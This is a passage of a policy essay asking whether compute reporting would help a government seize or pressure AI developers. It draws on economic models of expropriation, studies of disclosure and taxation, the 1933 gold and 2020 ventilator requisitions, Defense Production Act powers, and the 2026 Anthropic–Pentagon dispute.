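If the ruler sees 40% of the asset, seizure brings in 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. That is less than the cost of 30, so the ruler doesn't try. If a new reporting rule lets the ruler see 70%, seizure brings in 35 and leaves a net gain of 5. The break-even point is 60%, where seizure brings in 30.

The effect of the reporting rule depends heavily on the share that the ruler can take:

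| Share of the visible asset that the ruler can take | Amount taken if 40% is visible | Amount taken if 70% is visible | Break-even visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 17.5 | None; even full visibility yields only 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 35 | 60% |
| 80% | 32 | 56 | 37.5% |

The reporting rule changes a ruler's decision from holding back to seizing the asset only if the share is between about 43% and 75%. With a share of 25%, the ruler never tries to seize it, however good the information. With 80%, the ruler would have seized it before the rule existed, and the rule only increases the amount seized. As in the farming model, information changes behaviour within a limited range, and the area outside that range is wide.

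Reports could also make enforcement cheaper, because officials would know which building to go to. If the cost in the middle row fell from 30 to 20, the break-even point would drop to 40%.

The ruler may be able to extract a payment just by threatening to seize the asset. With 40% of the asset visible, the threat isn't credible, because seizure would cost the ruler 10 more than it brought in. At 70%, the owner would lose 35 from a seizure and the ruler would gain 5, so both would be better off with any payment between those amounts. The ruler could demand 25 to leave the owner alone, and counting only seizures would miss this harm from the reports.

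### Investment and broken promises

Seizing the asset may discourage new investment, leaving the ruler less to take later. In the illustration, the ruler gains only 5 by seizing the asset at 70% visibility. If the lost investment would have yielded tax with a present value of 6, a far-sighted ruler should leave the asset alone. A ruler who expects to lose power next year has less reason to hold back.

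Even a far-sighted ruler has trouble convincing investors that taxes will stay low. The ruler wants to promise low taxes before they invest, but gains by breaking that promise once they have built something they can't easily undo. Investors can see this coming, so they may invest little even if the ruler means well.

*Privacy, Time Consistent Optimal Labour Income Taxation and Education Policy* (Konrad, 1999) shows that this can make ignorance useful to a government that wants only to improve its citizens' lives. In the model, identical young people choose how much effort to put into education, and more effort raises their chance of becoming highly productive. The government then sets taxes, and people decide how much to earn.

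Suppose first that the government can see how productive each person is. It taxes the highly productive so that everyone has the same income to spend. The highly productive still put in more effort to earn more before tax, so they end up worse off than everyone else. Young people foresee this and put no effort into education, even if the government provides it free.

If the government can't see productivity, a highly productive person can pass for an ordinary worker by earning less. To prevent this, the government has to let productive people keep some of the benefit of their ability. People then have a reason to put some effort into education, and everyone expects to be better off than under the fully informed government. They still invest less in education than they would without the tax.

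Konrad's result depends on the government being unable to commit to future tax rates. If it could, it would have no need to stay ignorant. A credible promise to stay ignorant is also hard to make, because once people have invested, the government would do better to collect the information. Konrad notes that many countries had been weakening their constitutional limits on collecting information, citing a German reform that let police bug private conversations in organised-crime cases.

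Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, study an executive who can seize part of the return on an investment after ordinary taxes. In the model, some executives always respect the tax law and others are opportunists. Investors can't tell which kind they have until an opportunist seizes something. Opportunists weigh what they could seize now against the future benefit of still being trusted.

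In a simplified version with invented numbers, an investment returns 100, an opportunistic executive can seize half of what remains after tax, and a good reputation is worth 45 to the executive. With no tax, the executive seizes 50 and leaves the investor with 50. With a 20% tax, 80 remains and the executive can seize only 40. That is less than the reputation is worth, so the executive seizes nothing and the investor keeps 80, which is more than with no tax.

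Lukyanov and Ly prove that a similar effect can persist when investment, work, wages and tax revenue all adjust. Under certain conditions, shifting taxes from labour to capital without changing total revenue makes the executive more likely to respect the law. But compliance does less for an executive's reputation when opportunists comply more often, so investment rises only if investors' improved chance of keeping their returns outweighs this effect.

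They don't model observability, but they do vary the exposed share, the part of the after-tax return that the executive can seize. The executive is certain to comply only if the after-tax return is no more than the value of the reputation divided by the exposed share. With a reputation worth 45, the limit is 90 when half the return is exposed and 60 when three-quarters is. If better reports increased the exposed share, they would lower the amount of investment that reputation could protect.

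The tax result holds only if ordinary tax revenue goes into a budget that the executive can't raid, and only if the executive is seizing income. Lukyanov and Ly warn that taxing income need not reduce the temptation if the executive can take the physical asset itself. The model is therefore less reassuring for an owner of expensive equipment than for someone who depends on a yearly payment.

### Secure property under a well-informed ruler

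These models give two explanations of why a powerful ruler might respect property. In the farming model, the ruler does so out of ignorance. The economic historian Douglass North argued that rulers grant property rights to encourage investment. In *The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights*, Benati, Guerriero and Zaina (2022) make the related argument that elites who cannot make credible direct promises can still encourage investment by granting stronger property rights and giving other people control over taxation and spending.

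A new reporting rule could end owners' security if they are safe because the ruler doesn't know what they have, but their security may survive if it comes from the ruler needing them to keep investing. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman themselves think North's account fits later economies, in which private capital matters more than land. North's explanation seems the better starting point for an industry that depends on continual private investment, though it assumes a ruler who is willing to wait for the returns.

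Courts can make a promise more reliable by reducing what the ruler can expect to gain from breaking it. Suppose that a court blocks half of all seizures and the ruler has to pay the 30 for enforcement either way. The expected amount taken falls from 35 to 17.5 at 70% visibility, and is only 25 at full visibility. Because this is always less than 30, the ruler has no reason to try at any level of visibility. This protection depends on the ruler's willingness to obey the court.

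*Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) argues that rulers were more likely to govern with councils when they lacked the information to raise revenue alone. A ruler who needs people to reveal what they own has a reason to give them a say in how much they pay. If that is right, new information could weaken the council as well as make owners easier to tax, because the ruler would no longer need the council's cooperation.

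An owner's ability to leave also limits how much a ruler can take. A tax announced in advance can't collect much more than it would cost the owner to move the asset to another country, however much of the asset is visible. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro applied the same reasoning to early states, which he thought arose where geography prevented farmers from escaping. But leaving takes time, and a ruler who knows where the asset is can seize it without warning or block the exit first.

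### When ignorance makes a ruler harsher

A poorly informed ruler may still take a great deal, but clumsily. In his Cato Unbound essay, Scott writes that badly informed officials tended either to miss resources they could have used or to demand so much that people fled or revolted.

Suppose a ruler wants 30 from three households that own 10, 30 and 80. Without knowing who owns what, the ruler might charge each household 10, which ruins the poorest. With accurate records, the ruler could raise the same 30 by charging each a quarter of its wealth. The poorest would then lose only 2.5, and the harm would be much smaller. But the ruler could also see from the records that the households had 90 left, so this benefit lasts only if something stops the ruler from asking for more.

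A state may also need information to protect people from someone worse than the state. The economist Brad DeLong argues this in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010) with the example of Flavius Apion, a late Roman landlord whose hired men beat tenants who displeased him. An emperor who doesn't know what happens in the countryside can't stop such a landlord, so the tenants gain little from the emperor's ignorance. But Apion also headed the emperor's bureaucracy, so better records would presumably have reached the emperor through Apion's own officials.

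The 2019 paper by Mayshar and colleagues models farmers who choose between cereals, which both bandits and tax collectors can take, and root crops, which neither can. Farmers are better off under a selfish elite than under bandits. The elite stops hiring tax collectors when another would bring in less than his wage, while bandits keep arriving until robbery yields no more than foraging. The elite also announces a tax low enough to make growing cereals worthwhile. Farmers who believe the announcement plant cereals, which the elite can easily take, so they are better off only as long as the elite keeps its word.

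## What happened when states could see more of what people and firms owned?

To measure the effect of observability alone, a researcher would need two groups of owners whose property was equally easy to take, and a government that could see only one group's property. Such cases are rare because property that is easy to find is usually easy to take as well, and governments often demand information and property at the same time. Most of the available studies therefore measure something slightly different from seizure, such as how companies behave when they fear it or how investors react when a company has to disclose more.

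### Cereals and the first states

In the published version of their paper on cereals and root crops, Mayshar and colleagues test whether states arose where farmers grew crops that were easy to take. The older explanation is that fertile land produced a surplus, which paid for rulers and soldiers. The two explanations are hard to separate because land that favours cereals also tends to be productive, with a correlation of nearly 0.8 in their data.

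Mayshar and colleagues rely mainly on the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, most of which observers described in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It grades political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Simply comparing cereal growers with everyone else could mislead, since a state might make its farmers plant wheat. The researchers therefore use an instrumental variable, an outside influence on crop choice that should affect politics only through that choice. Their variable is the number of calories per hectare that the climate allows from the best cereal, minus the number from the best root crop.

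With this method, relying mainly on cereals raises a society by 1.17 levels, roughly the step from a tribe to a small chiefdom. Land productivity has no clear effect once the analysis includes crop type. Mayshar and colleagues then look for the same pattern in other data. For ancient times, they use the wild relatives of crops in each area as a sign of what farmers there could have domesticated.

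| Data | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 952 societies in the Ethnographic Atlas | Land that favours cereals more or less strongly | Growing mainly cereals adds 1.17 levels of political organisation |
| Territories of about 150 modern countries in AD 450 | Areas with wild relatives of cereals only, against areas with none | About 0.5 higher on a scale of 0 to 1, where the average is 0.38 |
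| The same territories from 1000 to 1950 | Before and after crops crossed the Atlantic | A typical rise in cereals' advantage (one standard deviation) adds 0.19 |
| Old World cities founded before AD 400 | Map squares with wild relatives of cereals only, against other squares | Chance of a city 19.7 percentage points higher, where the average is 4.9% |
| About 4,100 dated archaeological sites | Before and after farming began | More signs of hierarchy, but only where farming probably began with cereals |

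The Atlantic comparison is the most persuasive in principle, because the movement of crops across the ocean changed each region's options for reasons that had little to do with its earlier politics. Before 1500, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, while the Old World had the other cereals but only one of the four main root crops, the yam. Territories where cereals gained the most after the exchange became more hierarchical, and they had shown no such trend in the previous five centuries.

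Colonisation happened at the same time, however, and the effect shrinks by about a third when Mayshar and colleagues leave out colonies. The timing also doesn't quite fit, because most of the political change appears in the sixteenth century but, according to the same paper, farmers in Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth.

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) re-tested the ethnographic results of Mayshar and colleagues. They got almost the same numbers from the same data and code, but the results were less stable when they made reasonable changes to the method. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for cereals' advantage, the main estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. When they left out societies that did not farm, overall reliance on agriculture predicted hierarchy better than reliance on cereals did. Adding controls for climate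 also weakened the result in several versions of the analysis. They concluded that the alternatives offered "sometimes eroded support" for the original findings.

A result that loses statistical significance doesn't prove that cereals had no effect, especially when the sample is smaller. Cook and colleagues also did not re-examine the evidence from cities, archaeological sites or the Atlantic exchange. The *Journal of Political Economy*, which published the original paper, accepted a comment on it in 2025. It is still plausible that cereals encouraged hierarchy, but the figure of 1.17 levels now looks much less certain.

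The study's closest measure of extraction is the tax burden, scored from 0 (no sign of taxation) to 2 (regular or burdensome taxation). Growing cereals raises the score by about 1, which is large compared with the average of 1.09. But only 56 societies had the necessary data, and Mayshar and colleagues advise caution.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of observability. A society that switched from cassava to wheat became easier to assess, because an official can estimate a cereal harvest while it stands in the field, but it also became easier to rob. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Cereals could also have led to hierarchy because people needed leaders to manage shared granaries, protect trade or fight over the stores.

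States may even have begun as a way for people to work together. The American Economic Association's *Testing two theories of the origin of government* (2023) describes research by Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring on ancient Mesopotamia, where, for example, farmers needed someone to organise canals when a river moved away from their fields. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, reviews both extractive and cooperative theories and calls for more tests of how states formed. The cereals study is best read as evidence that rulers take what is convenient, which depends partly on what they can see.

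### Companies that make themselves hard to see

Owners who fear seizure may try to hide what they own. Durnev and Guriev (2011), in *Resource Curse*, looked for this among more than 16,000 companies in 84 countries. Using a difference-in-difference design, they measured the gap in transparency between companies prone to expropriation and other companies, then compared that gap between countries with insecure property rights and countries where property is safer. They found that vulnerable companies were less transparent where property rights were weak, and that this secrecy harmed investment and growth.

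An earlier version, *The Resource Curse* (Durnev and Guriev, 2008), used a different sample of 72 industries in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. It measured vulnerability by how closely an industry's profits followed the price of oil, on the theory that a government can take a windfall more easily than profits that depend on good management. Its measure of secrecy combined the quality of companies' reported earnings, trading patterns that suggest insiders know more than other investors, and the amount of company-specific information in share prices.

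Durnev and Guriev found that oil and gas companies were more secretive than other companies in 26 of 31 countries. The gap was generally wider in countries with more predatory governments (correlation 0.42). They also estimated the effect on growth. In Venezuela, where the risk of expropriation was high, the oil and gas industry would grow 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than agriculture. In Norway the difference would be close to zero.

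Their model suggests why the most visible profits might be at the greatest risk. A government sees a profit of π and decides what share of it, x, to take. Taking it costs the government x²/(2P), where P is higher if the profit is easier to take. The government gains most when

x = P × π

If P is 0.004, for example, the government takes 20% of a visible profit of 50, which is 10, and 40% of a visible profit of 100, which is 40. Doubling the visible profit quadruples the loss, so a company that earns 100 can save 30 by appearing to earn 50.

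Companies in the model still have a reason to disclose their profits, because investors pay more for shares in a company that can prove them. The most profitable companies therefore disclose, and the less profitable ones hide. The government learns exactly what investors learn, so a company that discloses takes on added risk in return for cheaper capital. A company that reports confidentially to a government takes a similar risk without getting cheaper capital.

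Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of Yukos, once Russia's largest oil company, disclosed his stake and brought respected foreigners onto the board, and the company's market value rose fifteenfold in less than four years. The Russian government then expropriated the company and imprisoned him. According to Durnev and Guriev, many people believed that Yukos's openness about its value was partly to blame, but so were Khodorkovsky's political ambitions, and one case cannot show how much each mattered. Durnev and Guriev also cite a study by Goriaev and Sonin, who found that the attack on Yukos hurt the shares of more transparent Russian companies more than those of less transparent ones.

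This research is good evidence that companies become more secretive when they fear extraction. It is weaker evidence that visibility leads to extraction, because the main comparison tests how the ease of taking profits affects transparency. Companies may also overestimate the danger. The measure of secrecy is indirect, and unpredictable oil earnings can make honest accounts look unreliable, although comparing the same industries across countries reduces this problem.

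Hiding causes losses even if the government never seizes anything. Investors have worse information, so they put money in the wrong places, and vulnerable industries grow more slowly. A company that expects officials to misuse a report also has a reason to make it less accurate, which would be a problem for a regulator that relies on companies' own figures.

### What investors feared from a disclosure rule

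Section 1504 of the Dodd–Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required oil, gas and mining companies listed in the United States to publish what they paid to foreign governments. Campaigners hoped citizens could then ask what their leaders had done with the money. Companies objected that host governments would use the figures to demand higher payments, and that competitors without a US listing would have an advantage.

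Few companies had volunteered this information. Healy and Serafeim's *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* examined 461 pairings of a company with a host country and found that the company disclosed nothing in about 93% of them and everything in about 4%. Between 2006 and 2009, four companies increased their disclosure in a total of eleven country cases. In nine of those, the press had recently implicated the company in a controversy in that country.

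Healy and Serafeim then did an event study, which measures how share prices moved in the few days around news. They compared the returns of 26 oil and gas companies with those of the stock market where each had its main listing. The companies lost an average of 1.2% against the market, or roughly $1 billion each, around the first Senate committee discussion of the rule and the passage of the act.

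The losses were larger for companies that had more to fear from host governments. Companies operating in countries with many past nationalisations lost about 3.1 percentage points more than others. Those operating in Angola, Cameroon, China or Qatar, where companies said local law banned such disclosures, lost 3.8 points more. Companies lost less if they already published more of their payments, had few foreign assets or were not listed in the United States.

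These estimates are fragile. Healy and Serafeim related share returns to six characteristics of only 26 companies, so a few companies could have had a large effect on the results. Their comparison with the whole market also doesn't remove the effects of news specific to the oil industry. There was plenty of such news when Dodd–Frank became law in July 2010, because BP was still dealing with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

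Still, this study comes closer than the cereals research to isolating the effect of information, because the rule did not make an oilfield any easier to seize. A host government already knew how much a company had paid it, but it would have learned what the company paid elsewhere and could have used the comparison in negotiations. Competitors and campaigners would have learned the same thing, so the fall in share prices probably reflects several fears.

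This evidence also reflects only what investors expected. A federal court threw out the first version of the rule in July 2013, before companies had to file anything. Healy and Serafeim therefore could not check whether host governments would have used the figures to take more from companies.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, founded in 2003, made governments more visible as well as companies. Companies report what they paid, governments report what they received, and an independent team compares the two. By 2014, 48 countries had implemented its standards and published more than 237 reports covering over $1.5 trillion in revenue. Payments were more likely to exceed declared receipts in more corrupt countries, which suggests that the reports revealed some missing money.

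Healy and Serafeim found that corruption ratings in highly corrupt countries improved by 0.14 to 0.19 points after the first report, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The larger figure is about the difference between Argentina's and Brazil's ratings. They could not rule out that other reforms in the same years caused the improvement. If the reports did contribute, they did so because citizens and outside groups could see what officials had received, which a confidential report to those officials would not have allowed.

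### Third-party reports to the Danish tax authority

Better information can also make ordinary taxation work. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

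Danish employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax authority. The audits found that people evaded tax on only about 0.3% of this income, but on around 40% of the income that they alone reported, such as earnings from self-employment. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so evasion was low overall. Out of every 100 kroner of income, the amount hidden was roughly

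(95 × 0.003) + (5 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 kroner.

Previous audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported. They had no effect on income that an employer or bank also reported, because people already declared almost all of it.

The experiment assigned audits at random, but not third-party reporting. Small business owners also differ from employees in other ways, such as being able to take cash more easily. But the tax authority had the same legal power to collect tax on both kinds of income, and the gap between 0.3% and 40% is so large that third-party reporting is by far the most likely explanation. The Danish study is therefore the best evidence here that a state collects more when it can see more of people's income, even if its power to take stays roughly the same.

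Whether that is a harm depends on the terms of the tax. An elected parliament sets Danish tax rates, taxpayers can appeal their assessments, and voters have kept one of the world's highest tax burdens for decades. Honest taxpayers also benefit when other people can't hide their income. Suppose Denmark taxed income at 30% and people hid 2.3% of it. If they hid 40% instead, Denmark would have to charge about 49% to raise the same revenue, and people who declared all their income would pay more to make up for those who didn't.

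A compute provider's record of a customer's chip-hours resembles an employer's wage report, because the party reporting the figure is not the one who could gain by understating it. The Danish result therefore suggests that compute reports could be accurate. It also means a company could probably do little to avoid a tax or requisition based on them.

### Gold in 1933

Governments have sometimes recorded what people held and then demanded it. The best-known American example is Franklin Roosevelt's gold programme during the banking crisis of 1933, though its official steps were not simply reporting followed by seizure.

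| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| March 1933 | The Federal Reserve Board asked its banks to list people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and did not return it by a deadline |
| 5 April 1933 | Executive Order 6102 required people to deliver most gold coin, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May |
| 28 August 1933 | Executive Order 6260 required those who still had gold to report it under oath |
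| 28 December 1933 | The Treasury ordered people to deliver nearly all the gold coin and bullion still in private hands |
| 31 January 1934 | Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce |

The April order let each person keep $100 in gold coin, plus rare coins and gold for industrial use. The government paid the old price for the gold it took, so someone who handed over 100 ounces received $2,067. Nine months later, the government valued the same gold at $3,500. Anyone who disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

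The government had information before it first demanded gold, but most of it came from banks rather than from owners. Banks knew who had withdrawn gold in the previous weeks, and the threat of a list made many people return it within days. The general duty to report gold came almost five months after the general duty to deliver it. By then, reporting served mainly to find people who had not complied or who held gold under an exemption.

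Gold kept at home was much harder for the government to find than gold in a bank. Frederick Barber Campbell, a New York lawyer, kept thousands of ounces of gold in a vault at the Chase National Bank. When he tried to withdraw it in September 1933, the bank refused, and prosecutors soon charged him under the August order. According to official figures, about $287 million in gold coin was still outside the government's hands in early 1934. Some of it was lost or abroad, and some was presumably hidden.

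In this episode, it is almost impossible to separate how visible the gold was from how easy it was to take. Gold in a bank was on the books, and the bank could also refuse to hand it over to its owner. Roosevelt could start the programme without a long-standing gold register, but he needed the banks' cooperation and a new emergency law, which Congress had passed in a single day on 9 March.

### Ventilators in 2020

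New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, made a similar demand during the first wave of COVID-19. Hospitals were already reporting their beds and equipment to the state Health Department. On 3 April 2020, Cuomo said he would take unused ventilators and protective equipment from institutions. He planned to have the National Guard collect them and to lend them to hospitals that were running short, mostly in and around New York City. Officials and hospitals elsewhere in the state objected that their own patients might soon need the machines.

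Four days later, Cuomo signed Executive Order 202.14. It required any organisation in the state to report its medical equipment to the Health Department and let the department move any equipment the holder did not need immediately or in the near future. The state had to return the equipment when the emergency passed or pay the market price.

Existing hospital reports probably helped officials judge how many ventilators were idle. Other organisations had not been part of the hospital reporting system, and the order that first required them to report their ventilators also allowed the state to take them. The announcement came four days before the order, which gave any institution that wanted to hide a ventilator time to do so.

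The state does not appear to have taken ventilators by force. Hospital admissions peaked below the worst forecasts, and some institutions lent equipment voluntarily, including a nursing home near Albany that offered 35 ventilators. The order may have encouraged such offers, but there is no good way to tell how many would have been made without it.

The gold and ventilator programmes suggest that keeping a government uninformed offers only limited protection in an emergency. Officials can impose a reporting duty in days if they have the legal authority and most people obey. An existing inventory saves those days and gives owners less time to move or hide their property. That advantage would be small for ventilators in a hospital ward but larger for property that an owner could quickly send abroad.

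### Oil stocks that the government left alone

American oil companies have reported their stocks to the federal government for decades without having them seized. Since 1979, the Energy Information Administration has required a sample of refiners, pipeline operators and storage companies to report how much crude oil and fuel they hold every week. The agency publishes totals by region and keeps most company-level figures confidential. Officials can learn roughly how much fuel is in storage and where, and stored oil is not especially hard to seize.

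When the surveys began, the government still controlled oil prices and made some refiners sell crude to others. President Ronald Reagan ended those controls in January 1981, but the weekly reports continued. The federal government does not appear to have requisitioned companies' commercial stocks since then, despite several wars and price shocks.

The US government could get oil without seizing private stocks. It could buy fuel for the armed forces and release crude from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which it already owned. Seizing private stocks would also have discouraged companies from storing oil before the next shortage. Douglass North's account of property rights would predict this kind of restraint. One industry in one country can't show how common such restraint is, but it shows that a government can collect detailed, regular inventories of private property without seizing it.

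The government has, however, used the reports to apply pressure. In August 2022, after East Coast gasoline stocks fell to their lowest level in nearly a decade, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm wrote to seven large refiners. She urged them to build up supplies at home instead of exporting more, and warned that the administration might otherwise consider new requirements or emergency measures. The government took no fuel, but its threat drew on figures that the industry was legally required to report.

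## What could a government take from an AI developer, and would compute reports help?

American officials have left private oil stocks alone for decades, but they have been more willing to intervene with AI and chip companies. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the government demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue from China, blacklisted Anthropic and reportedly considered using a Korean War law to influence who ran Nvidia. It does not appear to have used a compute report in any of these cases. Whether such reports would add to its leverage depends on what the law lets it take and what it can already find out without them.

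| What the government might want | Main legal route in the US | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a company's chips, ahead of other customers | Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act | Must promote national defence; needs regular renewal by Congress |
| The chips themselves | Purchase, or seizure under a few narrow laws | The government must pay compensation; the act's requisition power lapsed in 1953 |
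| Access to a model | Contract or voluntary agreement; possibly a priority order | Unclear whether officials can order a version that the company doesn't sell |
| Fees | A tax, or a condition on an export licence | Only Congress can create a tax, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports |
| Shares in the company | A negotiated investment | Disputed legal basis |
| Influence over its decisions | No general power; officials can threaten to use the others | Courts can block unlawful retaliation |

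### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the main American law for directing private production. Congress passed it in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) explains that the original act also let the president requisition property, fix wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labour disputes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, and in 1953 Congress let those additional DPA powers lapse. A president who wanted to take an AI company's chips outright would therefore need another law.

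Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can still require companies to accept orders that promote national defence, if they are able to fill them, and to put those orders ahead of other work. An agency uses this power by putting a priority rating on its order. A rated order takes precedence over unrated or lower-rated ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. If the army placed a rated order for time on 20,000 of a cloud company's chips, the company would have to provide it even if that delayed a customer's training run. The army would pay for the time, and the Defense Production Act protects the company from being sued for damages by the customer.

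Allocation is a broader power that allows the president to distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. On its face, this would let a president order a cloud company to reserve a fifth of its capacity for defence work.

The act does require the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. But the president makes these findings personally. In March 2020, President Trump made them for ventilators and protective equipment five days after declaring a national emergency.

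It is also unclear whether this limit covers rented computing. An AI chip is a material, but rented time on one looks more like a service, which the limit doesn't mention. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the findings as a condition for any use of these powers, but the statute requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution. A company would want a court to adopt CRS's broader reading.

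Priority orders are easier to use on cloud companies than on developers. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can normally refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A developer that sells access to its models but has never rented out its chips could try to refuse on this ground. But the department can override the refusal, and an allocation order might avoid the problem.

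The act excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use a priority order to make engineers stay. If it took over the chips and the staff left, it could lose much of the chips' value, because a cluster is difficult to run without the people who know it.

A government order for computing capacity can do a lot of damage to a developer even if the government pays for it. Suppose a developer is using 250,000 chips for a training run that should take 90 days. If the government claims 100,000 of them at the start, the run will take 150 days on the remaining chips. The payment covers the use of the chips but not the two-month delay, which could use up a large part of the developer's lead over openly downloadable models. Because of that risk, an official might obtain a concession just by mentioning such an order.

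Another law comes closer to seizure. The federal regulation on rated orders, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, cites section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president order articles or materials for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If the supplier refuses, the government can take possession of its plant and run it, with compensation. This power suits a factory that makes shells or trucks much better than a data centre that rents out computing time.

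A company could also challenge an unusual order as beyond what Congress intended. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. NDU Press (2025), the US National Defense University's publisher, points out that the DPA uses the kind of broad language that the court has recently found too unclear. But a court case takes time, and a company in the middle of a training run might prefer to settle.

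### The reporting duty under the same law

The 2023 requirement to report large training runs and computing clusters was also based on the DPA. A compute report collected this way is an industrial survey under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, even if officials want it mainly for safety reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have received the reports, also administers the priority system for most industrial goods.

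Before using the survey power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a safety regulator held a good inventory of the country's AI chips, the bureau would have a weaker case for demanding its own, though it might ask the regulator for a copy.

Some critics objected to this combination of safety and defence from the start. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union complained that AI companies would take instructions on safety from officials using "wartime authorities". The group also doubted that AI could be very dangerous, since no model had yet matched a gold medallist at the Mathematical Olympiad. Models reached that level in 2025, but the complaint about wartime powers doesn't depend on how capable they are.

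Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them that November (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed it on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

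Another lapse would not necessarily protect companies for long. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 renewals of the act by 2023. After it expired in October 1990, Congress took ten months to renew it and then backdated the renewal. The survey power may outlast the rest of the act, because the section that grants it gives the president two more years to use it. The Congressional Research Service does not list that section among the provisions exempt from expiry, so a company could dispute the extra two years. If they apply, the government could keep collecting information after its power to give orders had lapsed.

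A bill in the House, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also limit control of a material in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. The emergency requirement would be a modest restraint, since the president declares national emergencies. The time limit could matter more to an AI developer, although a year is long enough to ruin its market position.

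### Buying instead of taking

Much recent use of the DPA has involved money rather than orders. The act lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, promise to buy their products and install equipment in their factories. On 22 October 2026, President Trump invoked it to allow financial support for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, so DPA spending may soon be much larger.

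The government has also been buying shares in companies. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, lists a 15% stake in the mining company MP Materials, worth $400 million, and 10% of Trilogy Metals. Press argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for these investments and that the likely justifications don't hold up. The DPA Modernization Act would set conditions for using the DPA to buy equity.

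A compute report would add little to a negotiation over shares, because an investor can ask to see the company's books before buying. It would be more useful to officials if the company didn't want to sell and they were looking for something to threaten.

The government could also obtain chips before any developer receives them. Vanderbilt University's page *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act* summarises Joel Dodge's proposal to use the DPA to acquire semiconductors and other hardware for a public cloud. A priority order to Nvidia would put the government ahead of companies already waiting for chips. Officials would need to know what Nvidia was making but wouldn't need an inventory from any developer.

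A government with plenty of its own computing power has less reason to take a company's. The Trump administration asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress had not approved the full request at the time of the article, and new data centres would take time to build. Until they were ready, the chips the government could most easily use in an emergency would still belong to private companies.

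### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the news outlet SAN, talks broke down in late February 2026 after Anthropic asked the Pentagon to commit to not using its software for autonomous weapons or spying on Americans. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with any company connected to the Pentagon. News reports at the time also described a threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model without the restrictions.

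The government had leverage over Anthropic because it was a large customer and because many of Anthropic's partners also worked for the government. The threat did not depend on how many chips Anthropic had or how many operations it had used in training. There is no sign that officials consulted a compute report, and no American law required one at the time.

Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both do business with the Pentagon. A report of how much capacity each supplied could have made the threat more precise by helping officials estimate how badly losing either supplier would hurt Anthropic. Officials already knew about the partnerships because the companies had announced them.

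The pressure also had limits. A federal judge ruled in March that the blacklisting was likely unlawful retaliation, and the government was still appealing in June. SAN reports that more than 100,000 people on top-secret government networks kept using Claude after the president's order. The threat to stop buying Claude was less credible because the government found it hard to give up.

### Nvidia's export licences and its chief executive

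In August 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China if it gave the US government 15% of the revenue. He later allowed sales of the more advanced H200 in return for 25%. SAN reports similar arrangements for Intel and AMD.

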